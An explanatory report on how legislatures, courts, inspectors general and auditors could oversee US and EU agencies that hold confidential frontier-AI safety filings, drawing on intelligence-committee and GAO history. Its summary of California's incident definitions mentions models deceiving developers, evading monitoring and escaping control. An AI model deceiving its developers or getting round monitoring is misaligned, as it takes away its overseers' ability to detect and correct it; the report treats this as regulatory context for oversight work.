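# Legislative, judicial and inspector-general oversight of agencies holding confidential AI information

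## Confidential AI filings and the bodies that could check who reads them

Governments in the United States and Europe now collect safety information about artificial intelligence that they keep from the public. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, send public bodies reports of dangerous incidents and summaries of their own risk assessments, and some let government staff test models before release. A confidential filing is safety information that a developer gives to a government body and that a law or an agreement shields from public release. The body that receives and keeps it is the holding agency. Oversight of the holding agency is separate from regulation of the developer. It concerns whether officials read filings, understand them and act on them properly, and who outside the agency could find out if they did not.

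California passed the first American state law on frontier AI safety in September 2025, New York completed its version in March 2026, and Illinois followed that July. All three use the same core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the same definitions recur from state to state.

### What developers file

An incident report concerns what the states call a critical safety incident. The California Legislature, in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defined four kinds:

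- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

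Harm counts as "catastrophic" here only if the model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

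When a model deceives its developer, the evidence may exist only in the company's own logs, and the incident report may be the only account that reaches anyone outside the company. Other incidents, such as deaths and billion-dollar losses, leave victims who can sue or contact a newspaper. The report on a deception can also be brief, since California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time.

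The second type of filing also concerns internal use. Developers run their own models inside the company, sometimes for months before release, and a model can do harm there that no customer would see. When a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It sends the state a confidential summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The developer produces both the assessment and the summary, and the public may not know that the models exist.

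In model tests, the developer supplies access and government staff produce the findings. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the US Congressional Research Service, describes earlier testing agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In June 2026, President Trump set up a wider voluntary scheme with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, agencies use a classified test to decide whether a model has advanced cyber capabilities. A model that meets the threshold is a covered frontier model, and its developer may give the government access for up to 30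 days before other trusted partners get it.

### Why governments withhold the filings

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. The reasons are clearest in the rules on documents developers must publish, which allow redactions to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A useful risk assessment may reveal to rivals how a company trains and guards its models. If an incident report explains how a model got around its monitoring, it could help someone make that happen again deliberately.

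Candour is another argument for confidentiality, though it is not among those statutory grounds. The developer makes the initial decision about whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, and it writes the account. If it expects competitors, journalists and plaintiffs to read that account, it has a reason to report late, define incidents narrowly and have its lawyers do the drafting. The argument is stronger for the federal scheme, which developers can decline to join, than for the states, where filing is compulsory and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

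These are reasons to keep information from the public and competitors, but they don't settle whether an overseer, such as a judge or auditor bound by the same duty of secrecy, should see the filings. Each additional reader does add some risk of a leak, and the Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems may attract malicious actors.

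### The holding agencies

The main recipients, as of December 2026, are these:

- In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services takes both incident reports and internal-use summaries through a secure portal, which it describes on its page for the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES.
- In New York, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services will take them under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in effect from 1 January 2027 according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
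- In Illinois, both go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and incident reports also go to the state attorney general, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.
- In the US Commerce Department, the unit that tests frontier models is CAISI, renamed in autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
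- Executive Order 14409 gives the federal testing scheme to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
- In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models and holds developers' documents under the confidentiality rules of the EU's AI Act.

The agencies holding these filings include disaster planners, a financial regulator and an intelligence agency. Each already answers to somebody for its older work, but whether that oversight covers the new filings has to be examined separately for each agency.

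### A problem of hidden information

An agency that holds confidential AI filings acts for the public, but the public cannot see the filings, so it cannot compare what the agency knew with what it did. Economists call this problem asymmetric information, where one party acts on another's behalf and knows things the other cannot observe.

An agency might ignore a warning, for instance by logging a developer's report that a model has been disabling part of its monitoring and taking no further action. California's Office of Emergency Services must review such a report but may decide whether to pass it to anyone else. An agency might also favour a firm, accepting a thin quarterly summary from one company while pressing its rival for detail. The rival could not prove the unequal treatment from the annual reports that the states require, because these contain only anonymised and aggregated figures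 on incidents. Officials might also misuse what they learn, for instance by trading shares on news of an unreleased model or by exploiting a software flaw that a developer disclosed so that it could be fixed.

Secrecy also prevents an honest agency from showing that it acted properly. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials cannot demonstrate that this decision was sound if they keep the test results secret, because outsiders need those results to judge it.

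A distinction from political science helps explain why ordinary oversight works poorly for confidential AI filings. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), drawing on a 1984 article by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes "police patrol" from "fire alarm" oversight. In police patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, as in annual budget hearings. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and complain, and then looks into what they report. Fire alarm oversight takes Congress little effort and covers a wide range of agency activity. The manual's example is the 2014 scandal over long waits for care at veterans' hospitals. News organisations and the department's own inspector general reported the delays and the deaths of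 waiting patients, Congress investigated, and legislation followed.

Those patients and their families knew how long they had waited. Outside the agency that holds a confidential filing, only the developer that wrote it has comparable knowledge of it, and a developer may be content for the agency to shelve its warning. Employees can still raise an alarm, and the California and Illinois laws provide for whistleblower reports, but both laws exempt those reports from public-records requests. Much of the oversight therefore depends on patrols by people with the authority to open the files.

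Recent news about CAISSI shows how little an outsider can establish. According to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the unit has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A month earlier, Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), had relayed a report by The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. None of this is evidence that anyone altered or buried a test result, and closer White House involvement might even improve coordination. But with the research unpublished, an outsider cannot independently tell better coordination from political interference. As of 10 September, the White House had also not released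 the framework it finalised in August for the wider federal testing scheme, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Three kinds of overseer

An overseer is a legislature, a court, or an inspector general or auditor with power to examine the holding agency.

Legislatures have the broadest reach. The Congressional Research Service defines congressional oversight as the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies, programmes, activities and policy implementation. Committees hold hearings, request documents and control budgets, and they can change the law if they dislike what they find. Legislatures usually handle secret material through a small committee whose members and staff are authorised to read it.

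An inspector general (IG) is an official inside an agency who audits and investigates it and reports to both its head and the legislature. Public auditors do similar work from outside. Since 1990, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has kept a list of federal operations at high risk of waste, fraud, abuse and mismanagement. Inspectors and auditors can spend months examining an agency's files, which legislators can seldom do, but they generally make recommendations and leave others to act on them.

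Judges can issue orders that an agency must obey, but only after someone brings a case. A judge may then read disputed documents privately (in camera review) and decide whether the agency has followed the law. Bringing a case is difficult because people will not sue over a filing they do not know exists, and Executive Order 14409 contains the standard clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court.

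Two rival proposals do without these overseers. One is to publish far more, so that the public can do the checking. The other is to confine the filings to a small group in the executive branch, on the view that each additional reader brings more danger than benefit.

### Four tests for an overseer

An overseer can have the legal power to examine an agency and still do it badly. To oversee confidential filings well, it must be told about them, understand them, be able to act or speak on what it learns, and keep the material safe while staying independent.

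For an oversight body, being told means learning that a filing exists early enough, and in enough detail, to act on it. An annual total of incidents, for example, may reach a committee long after the model involved has gone on sale.

The filings are harder to understand than they may appear because they are short and the developer selects what goes into them, so a reader has to notice what is left out. Illinois recognised this difficulty when it required large developers to hire independent auditors. Unlike legislators and judges, these auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

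An overseer that has the information and understands it may still be unable to act or speak. If a committee member reads in a secure room that an agency ignored a serious warning, but is not allowed to tell colleagues or order a remedy, the agency loses nothing by informing that member. Acting can mean cutting a budget, issuing an order or opening an investigation, and speaking can mean saying publicly that something is wrong, even without technical detail.

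Safety and independence should be tested together because measures that protect one can damage the other. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on company premises and lets them restrict auditors' note-taking, but it also bans any financial interest between auditor and developer. Without that ban, the security rules would leave the auditor dependent on the company's good will. A body overseeing an agency that holds confidential AI information runs the same risk if the agency controls the reading room, the clearances and the list of documents available for review.

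### Access rights and reporting duties

The law can give an overseer information in two ways. An access right lets the overseer obtain records on its own initiative, while a reporting duty requires the agency holding the information to inform the overseer without being asked.

From 2029, an Illinois Act requires the state's emergency management agency to send the General Assembly a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. This reporting duty does not give legislators a right to read the original accounts. The Act provides only that the agency or the attorney general "may" pass incident reports to the General Assembly, so a legislator who wanted to read them would have to rely on whatever general powers the legislature has to demand documents. The drafters did include an access right elsewhere in the Act, which requires a developer to show the agency its auditor's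 report, with redactions, "upon request".

Oversight requires both a duty on the agency to report and a right for the overseer to see the agency's files. The agency chooses the wording of its reports, so an overseer without access cannot check them against the files. An overseer that has access but receives no reports may never learn that there is a file to ask for.

Rights of access can also lead to disputes. After a coalition of American Indian tribes defeated an American force under General Arthur St. Clair in 1791, the House of Representatives asked the administration for documents about the battle. According to the Congressional Research Service, this is generally considered the first formal congressional investigation. President Washington provided the documents, but he also concluded that the executive should refuse to release papers whose disclosure "would injure the public". Presidents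 and Congress have argued over the extent of that exception ever since.

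## The case for cleared legislative committees

In the late 1970s Congress and the presidency partly resolved their dispute over access to secret documents when each chamber set up a small committee to receive intelligence that most legislators would never see. Supporters argue that a democracy can keep secrets and still have elected officials check them if it shares the secrets with a few of those officials. Voters cannot judge a covert operation or a confidential test of an AI model, but they can vote out a legislator who judges it badly. Members of the opposing party sit on the same committee and read most of the same documents, which makes it harder for a president's allies to hide a failure. A committee can also act without waiting for a lawsuit, and it can deny officials funding if their answers are inadequate.

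The word "cleared" strictly applies only to staff, who generally need a security clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). Members see classified material because of the office they hold.

### The inquiries of 1975–76

Until the 1970s, a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees informally oversaw the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the agency had spied on antiwar activists and other dissidents inside the United States. The Senate and House each responded by setting up a select committee, the Senate's under Senator Frank Church and the House's later led by Representative Otis Pike. Church's committee documented CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, a long FBI campaign to disrupt domestic political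 groups, and the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' telegrams. The committee's findings are still the best evidence for legislative oversight, because elected outsiders with access to the files exposed abuses that had gone on in secret for years.

In January 1976, near the end of Pike's inquiry, the House took up a resolution, summarised by Voteview, that barred his committee from releasing classified material unless the President certified that publication would not jeopardise intelligence activities. The House voted to withhold the committee's report, but someone leaked it, and the Village Voice printed much of it the next month. After that, supporters of a permanent committee had to show that legislators could both obtain secrets and keep them.

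The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 May 1976 by 72 votes to 22 (Kaiser 1978, *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). Senators had first voted on a similar idea more than twenty years earlier, and no previous intelligence committee had combined oversight with the power to write legislation (Raiford 1976, *To Create a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). The House created its own committee in July 1977.

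The Senate intelligence committee's founding resolution, which appears in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, limits what a majority party can do alone. The majority has only one more seat than the minority. The vice chairman, whom the minority leader picks, presides when the chairman is away, may sign subpoenas and controls at least 40 per cent of the money for staff. Eight of the fifteen seats go to members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees, so some members of each of those committees know what the intelligence committee knows.

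### What the executive must tell the committees

The 1976 resolution gave only the Senate's opinion that agencies "should" keep the committee informed. Congress made this a legal duty in 1980 and adopted the present wording in 1991. The President must ensure that both intelligence committees are "kept fully and currently informed" of American intelligence activities. That includes significant planned activities, significant failures and illegal activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023).

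The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires agency heads to report significant planned activities and failures in writing, with the relevant facts and an explanation of why the matter is important. They must also give either committee any material it requests for its work, including the legal basis for an activity. Both obligations apply only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. Agencies have sometimes used this qualification to tell the committees less than they wanted to know.

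The rules are strictest for covert action, an attempt to influence conditions abroad while concealing the American government's role. The President must first sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding may follow the decision by up to 48 hours, but it cannot approve an action retroactively. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the finding must name every agency that takes a significant part, and it cannot authorise anything that breaks the Constitution or a statute. The President then reports it in writing to the two committees, normally before the action starts. Agencies may not spend money on the action until a finding exists.

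A finding puts the President's name on the decision, so subordinates cannot run an operation and later leave it unclear who approved it. It also gives the committees a document to compare with what happened.

### The Gang of Eight

Congress created an exception in 1980, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains. The President may tell only eight people about a finding: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The President may add other congressional leaders. The exception has conditions, several of which Congress added in 2010:

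- The President must determine that limiting access is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States", and must give written reasons.
- The other members of the intelligence committees must receive notice that a restricted finding exists, with a general description of it.
- Within 180 days, the President must either open the finding to all committee members or send the eight leaders a fresh statement of reasons.
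- The President must keep a record of which members received the finding, and when.

The statute does not limit the number of 180-day renewals, so a restricted finding could stay restricted indefinitely. The President can also act without prior notice, but must then fully inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. For especially sensitive intelligence activities other than covert action, the executive sometimes briefs only the four senior committee members. This practice, known as the "Four Corners", is based on custom.

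Supporters can argue that the procedure includes the opposition even in its narrowest form. A president cannot lawfully use the exception to hide a mistake from the other party. However, half of the eight are not voting members of the intelligence committees, and none of them can bring a restricted finding to a committee whose other members have seen only the general description.

### Closed hearings and the budget

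The committees do most of their work on secret material in closed session. Under the *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, the House committee can close a hearing with as few as two members present, but one of them must belong to the minority and vote on the motion. Its briefings are always closed. A police officer guards the entrance to its offices, and staff keep a numbered register of the classified documents inside.

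The committees' strongest power is over money. Intelligence agencies may generally spend only what Congress has specifically authorised, apart from certain contingency funds and transfers that they must report to the committees. They may not spend anything on an activity for which Congress has denied funds. The committee report on each year's Intelligence Authorization Act includes a classified annex, where the committee can discuss particular programmes in secret. Under the *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), printed in the Congressional Record, members and staff may share the annex without special approval only with the executive, the House intelligence committee and the Senate Appropriations Committee. Other senators may therefore vote on the Act without having read the annex.

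The committees can also rebuke an agency publicly. They complained in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for 2026 that the previous year's act had required a working group on the lessons of the Ukraine war, but intelligence and defence officials had not set one up.

### What a briefed member may do

A member of the Senate committee may read any paper the committee holds. House committee members have nearly the same right, but it does not cover restricted findings. The House chair may also agree to a written request from the executive to withhold other material from members. The chair must consult the senior minority member first but does not need that member's consent.

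The Senate committee's security director may require anyone attending a closed meeting, including members, to leave their notes in the committee's secure storage. The House committee keeps any notes a visiting member takes on its classified material.

Access for staff is also limited. A House member may have no more than two cleared people in their personal office, and neither may see Sensitive Compartmented Information, which covers much intelligence about sources and methods. Members of the House committee therefore depend on committee staff for help with the most sensitive papers. The chair decides which of those staff need to know about the most tightly restricted programmes. Each senator on the Senate committee can choose one committee employee as a personal representative, who gets the same access as other committee staff. Even staff with access may be unable to judge a technical account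 of a dangerous AI model.

Senators on the committee may discuss what they learn with other senators, the House committee and executive officials who have proper access and an official need for the information. House members outside their chamber's committee face a stricter process for obtaining its secrets. They must apply in writing and justify the request, and the committee then consults the Director of National Intelligence and takes a recorded vote.

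Members may not decide on their own to make classified information public. Every House member who sees it swears not to disclose it without authority. Senators take no such oath, but their chamber's rules impose a similar restriction, and the Senate may censure or expel a member who leaks. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, so the chamber, not a court, would have to punish a member who read a secret aloud on the floor.

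Any member of the Senate committee can start the lawful process for publishing classified material by asking for a vote, which the committee must hold within five days. If a majority votes to release the material over the executive's objection, the committee consults the Senate's leaders and notifies the President. It may publish after five days unless the President personally objects in writing and certifies that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the President objects, the committee or the two party leaders can take the dispute to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and votes in public.

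On paper, then, Congress can overrule the President and release a secret. According to the headline of an Anchorage Daily News (2013) report on the procedure, the Senate committee does not use it. The House has an almost identical process, according to Point of Order's *Marking Time on the Nunes Memo (with update)* (2018). That year, the House committee voted to release a memo alleging surveillance abuses in the investigation of Russia's role in the 2016 election. President Trump did not object, and the committee published the memo days later. The episode is weak evidence about what would happen if a committee wanted to reveal something damaging to a sitting president.

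### The British committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee shows how much a cleared committee depends on who appoints its members and who can refuse them papers. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it has nine members from the two Houses of Parliament, none of them ministers. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House then approves its own members. The committee chooses its own chair, and in 2020 it elected Julian Lewis over Chris Grayling, whom the government favoured.

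The heads of the British intelligence agencies must give the committee what it asks for unless a Secretary of State vetoes disclosure. The minister may do so if the information is sensitive and national security requires withholding it, or if the minister would properly refuse such information to an ordinary parliamentary committee. The committee generally examines operations only after they have ended, unless the Prime Minister agrees otherwise or the government volunteers the information. It can bring the agencies' spending to public attention, but it does not authorise their budgets.

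The committee must also send its reports to the Prime Minister before Parliament sees them. After consulting the committee, the Prime Minister can require it to remove anything that would harm the agencies' work, though the published report must include a statement that material was removed. The committee sent its report on Russia to the Prime Minister in October 2019, and Parliament received it in July 2020, after a general election. American committees also face executive resistance, but they can issue subpoenas, help decide the budget and use a formal procedure to override an objection to publication.

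### Proposals for AI

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, makes the fullest argument for extending the American model to AI in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). The book covers the government's own use of AI in national security, where officials work in secret with systems whose reasoning even their designers struggle to explain. Decisions based on companies' confidential filings are a different subject, but they are also hard for anyone outside the executive to check because the technical evidence is secret.

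In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security article summarising her argument, Deeks proposes a statute, modelled on the covert action law, for high-risk national security AI. If Congress cannot agree on one, she wants it at least to require reports on how agencies use such systems. She also suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with permanent staff who would build technical knowledge for both chambers.

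Deeks gave more detail in *The Double Black Box* (2025), a podcast by Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja. The President would personally approve very high-risk uses on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, then notify Congress. She expected the prospect of questioning to change officials' behaviour early. If they know a committee will ask why a system chose one target over another, they have a reason to buy systems that can offer some explanation. If a system kept making serious mistakes, Congress could stop its funding until it improved. She conceded that relying on Congress might be less realistic than she would like, and agreed that competition with China could make legislators reluctant to impose limits.

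Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center objected in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025) that covert action notices concern a discrete set of identifiable acts. A military AI system may run in the background all day and produce countless outputs, so Congress would first have to decide which ones it wanted to hear about. Her objection is less serious for confidential filings, because an incident report or a quarterly risk summary is already a separate document with a date and a recipient. A law could require the holding agency to notify a committee whenever one arrives. Inaction is harder to catch, because an official can shelve a developer's warning without signing anything, whereas the law requires a signed finding before a covert action starts.

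### Which committees would claim the filings

The intelligence committees have the clearest claim to oversee the NSA's part of the federal testing scheme. One House subcommittee oversees all of the agency's programmes, policies, budget and operations. The Senate committee also handles the agency's budget, but the resolution that created it defines "intelligence activities" mainly in terms of foreign countries, covert action and domestic security threats. Testing an American company's model for hacking skill does not fit neatly within that definition.

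The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee also have an interest in CAISI because they oversee NIST. The homeland security committees oversee CISA, and the finance and banking committees oversee the Treasury. Test results for a single covered frontier model could therefore interest four groups of committees with different access rules, and none of them would necessarily see how all the agencies had acted.

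A joint committee would reduce that problem, and nuclear energy, another powerful technology with both military and civilian uses, provides a precedent. According to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?*, Congress took the phrase "fully and currently informed" from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. That act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw weapons work and later commercial nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1977. Critics came to see the committee as a champion of the industry, and any committee whose members build their careers on one technology runs the same risk.

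### Filings that are commercial secrets

An AI company might object that Congress built these committees for classified intelligence, while much of what developers file is commercially sensitive but unclassified. It might accept an agency's promise of confidentiality but still fear politicians who want publicity or favour a rival firm. The objection applies more to ordinary risk assessments and voluntary testing at CAISSI than to the federal cyber tests, which the executive has classified.

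Agencies generally cannot keep information from Congress just because it is confidential from the public. The Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold trade secrets from people who request records, but it expressly gives them no authority to withhold information from Congress. Senate rules also let committees close meetings to protect certain trade secrets and commercial information that the government obtained in confidence.

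The intelligence committees already protect some unclassified material. Members of the House committee may not reveal information they receive in closed session, whether or not it is classified. The Senate committee can mark material it holds "committee sensitive", store it securely and refer to the Ethics Committee anyone who discloses it. Other committees could adopt similar rules for AI filings without first persuading the executive to classify them.

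Publication is less well controlled. The President can object before the Senate committee releases information, but only if the information is classified and came from the executive branch. The committee could publish a company's unclassified trade secret by majority vote without having to warn the company. A law that sent confidential AI filings to a committee could fix this by giving the developer notice and a short period to object, while leaving the final decision to the legislature.

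## The case for inspectors general and public auditors

Legislators may not know which files to ask for. Supporters of inspectors general think a permanent inspector inside the agency can correct this, because the inspector's staff work with the agency's files all year and come across records that no committee would have known to request.

In an audit of semiconductor subsidies, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (Commerce OIG) found that NIST had properly assessed companies' eligibility. The auditors also noticed similar language in letters of support from four companies, which only someone with all the letters could have spotted. An auditor with the same access to CAISSI could compare its write-ups of two companies' models, or check whether a worrying finding in a draft had disappeared from the final version.

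Christopher Fox, the Intelligence Community's inspector general, told the House intelligence committee in his *Statement for the Record* (2026) that a stronger inspector would discourage misconduct "before it becomes policy, practice, or culture". He also suggested that one could have caught the abuses of the Church era sooner. Fox was asking Congress for more powers at the time. His historical claim is also hard to test because the CIA had no statutory inspector general until 1989.

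### The Inspector General Act

Congress set the pattern for these offices in the Inspector General Act of 1978, now part of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. The President nominates each department's inspector general, and the Senate confirms the choice. The choice must be based solely on integrity and ability in fields such as accounting, auditing, law and investigations, without regard to political affiliation. The inspector general works under the general supervision of the department's head, or of the deputy if the head delegates the task. No one else in the department may supervise the inspector general, and even the head normally may not stop an audit, investigation or subpoena.

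The President can remove an inspector general but must give both houses of Congress at least 30 days' written notice with "detailed and case-specific reasons" (Congressional Research Service, 2025), though Presidents have not always complied.

A department's inspector general has a right to all records available to the department that relate to its programmes. Under the U.S. Code, this right overrides any other law unless Congress has expressly named the inspector general and limited the access. A department's promise of confidentiality to an AI developer would therefore not keep a test result from its own inspector general.

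Inspectors can also subpoena documents from people and companies outside the federal government, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. An inspector could use this power to obtain a developer's copy of its correspondence with an agency and check it for anything missing from the agency's files. Inspectors may not subpoena federal agencies, but if officials unreasonably refuse a request, the inspector must report the refusal to the department's head without delay.

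Dual reporting, to the department's head and to Congress, takes two main forms, which the U.S. Code describes:

- The semiannual report covers significant problems and earlier recommendations that the department has not carried out. It must also describe any attempt to interfere with the inspector's independence, including restrictions on access or significant delays. The inspector delivers it to the head by 30 April and 31 October, and the head has 30 days to send it to Congress with any comments.
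- The seven-day letter is for "particularly serious or flagrant" problems. The inspector reports the problem to the head immediately, and the head must send the report to the relevant committees within seven calendar days. The head may add comments but may not hold the report back.

These rules do not let an inspector publish classified or other legally protected information, but they do not justify withholding information from Congress, except for tax records. If CAISSI had shelved a serious warning about a model, a committee could first learn of it through a seven-day letter.

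The department's head must decide how to respond to an audit's recommendations within six months of the report and complete any action within twelve. If the head misses the second deadline, the inspector general lists the matter in each semiannual report until the department finishes the work. An AI developer could release several new models before then.

### When a department's head can block a review

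Congress made exceptions to the ban on interference for some departments. The Secretary of Defense may stop the department's inspector general from conducting a review, or from seeing particular information, to preserve national security interests. PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Inspector General*, a copy of the statute, lists the subjects this power covers, including intelligence, sensitive operational plans and other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. If the Secretary uses the power, the inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to send Congress the reasons.

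Under the U.S. Code, the Treasury Secretary has a similar power over material on intelligence and national security, and also over policy deliberations whose disclosure could significantly influence the economy or the markets. Advice on whether to restrict a major company's new model might qualify, as might a test result showing that the model could break into banks' computers. The Secretary must give the inspector written reasons, and the inspector must send Congress a copy within 30 days. Congress would then know that the Secretary had intervened, but it would have to carry out the inspector's investigation itself.

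### The Intelligence Community's inspector and urgent concerns

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community works under a separate statute, 50 U.S.C. 3033, which PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* reproduces. The office reviews programmes within the authority of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. The President nominates the inspector general, who must have experience in intelligence or national security, and the Senate confirms the nominee.

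The President must give the intelligence committees specific written reasons at least 30 days before removing the inspector, and must identify any inquiry into the inspector that relates to the removal. The statute also bars the President from placing the inspector on "nonduty status" during those 30 days unless the inspector's presence in the workplace poses one of several defined threats. Without this rule, a president could send the notice and put the inspector on leave the same day.

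The inspector has direct access to all relevant records, and an agency cannot refuse access merely because of their classification level. But the inspector cannot subpoena an intelligence agency. The Director may block a review to protect "vital national security interests", but must then send the intelligence committees a statement of reasons within seven days. In each semiannual report, the inspector must certify whether the office has had full and direct access to the information it needed.

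The same statute gives intelligence employees and contractors a lawful way to bring a secret complaint to Congress. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern". That can mean a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, as long as it is a matter of national security and more than a disagreement about policy. Lying to Congress about an intelligence activity also counts, as does punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern. The procedure has four main steps:

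1. The employee gives the inspector general a written complaint. If that is not feasible, the inspector makes a written record of a spoken one.
2. Once the employee confirms the intention to report to Congress, the inspector has 14 days to determine whether the complaint appears credible. The inspector then sends the determination and the complaint to the Director.
3. The Director has seven days to forward both to the intelligence committees, with any comments.
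4. If the inspector does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may contact the committees directly. The employee must first notify the Director through the inspector, and must follow the Director's instructions on security.

An employee may also tell any member of the intelligence committees, or their staff, that a complaint exists and when the inspector received it. A committee can then ask about a complaint that does not reach it. No court can review how the inspector or the Director handles the complaint.

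Fox counted 52 urgent-concern complaints over five fiscal years, and said that delays and poor access to information had weakened his office's handling of them. The procedure also has gaps for AI. An NSA employee who thought the agency had concealed a dangerous test result could use the procedure only if testing an American company's model counted as an intelligence activity, which is uncertain. CAISI's own employees generally cannot use it because the Commerce Department is not part of the intelligence community. They can complain to their department's inspector general, but the 14-day deadline does not apply.

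### The Government Accountability Office

No department head supervises GAO's auditors. GAO can evaluate a federal programme on its own initiative, on the order of either chamber of Congress, or at the request of a committee with jurisdiction. In *Observations on GAO Access to Information on CIA Programs and Activities*, Hinton (2001), then a managing director at GAO, told two House subcommittees that staff spent almost 90 per cent of their time on work for congressional requesters.

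Agencies must give GAO information about their duties, powers, activities, organisation and financial transactions. GAO must then keep it as confidential as the law requires of the agency's head. If an agency refuses, GAO can sue for the records in a federal district court. It cannot use a lawsuit to obtain three categories of records:

- records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence
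- records that a statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO
- internal deliberations or law enforcement records, if the President or the White House budget director certifies that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.

According to Hinton, these exceptions limit GAO's ability to enforce its basic right of access but leave the right itself intact. The last exception could matter for AI because an agency's advice on whether to restrict a model might count as internal deliberation.

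GAO's experience with the CIA shows that a legal right may achieve little if the auditor cannot or will not enforce it. GAO audited some of the agency's spending after 1947, and in the late 1950s it proposed to examine whether CIA programmes were efficient and effective. The CIA's director agreed but restricted access to information. In May 1961 the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, concluded that the restrictions made comprehensive reviews impossible. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee accepted that view in July 1962, and GAO withdrew from all CIA audits that year.

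GAO still needed CIA information for other work. By 2001 it could usually get briefings on foreign threats, but the CIA refused requests that it regarded as oversight. It would not even tell GAO how many classified computer systems it had. The CIA maintained that Congress had intended the intelligence committees to be its only overseers. Hinton said secrecy was not the obstacle, because many GAO staff held high-level clearances. The committees had generally not asked GAO to review the CIA, and GAO decided not to press the matter.

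Aftergood (2006) reported in *GAO Says It Will Forego Oversight of Intelligence* that GAO's policy was to work directly on intelligence only if one of the intelligence committees asked. According to the Congressional Record, senators introduced a bill that year to reaffirm GAO's authority over the intelligence agencies, after an earlier attempt in 1987.

The argument had by then spread beyond the CIA. GAO had reviewed the FBI's counterterrorism programmes before Congress reorganised American intelligence in 2004 and the FBI's counterterrorism positions became part of the intelligence budget. In 2009 the FBI refused to cooperate with parts of a review that GAO proposed, arguing that they amounted to intelligence oversight. The Federation of American Scientists described the dispute in 2010, when the White House was threatening to veto a bill that would have strengthened GAO's role. That October,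 Congress settled for a law requiring the Director of National Intelligence to issue a directive on GAO's access.

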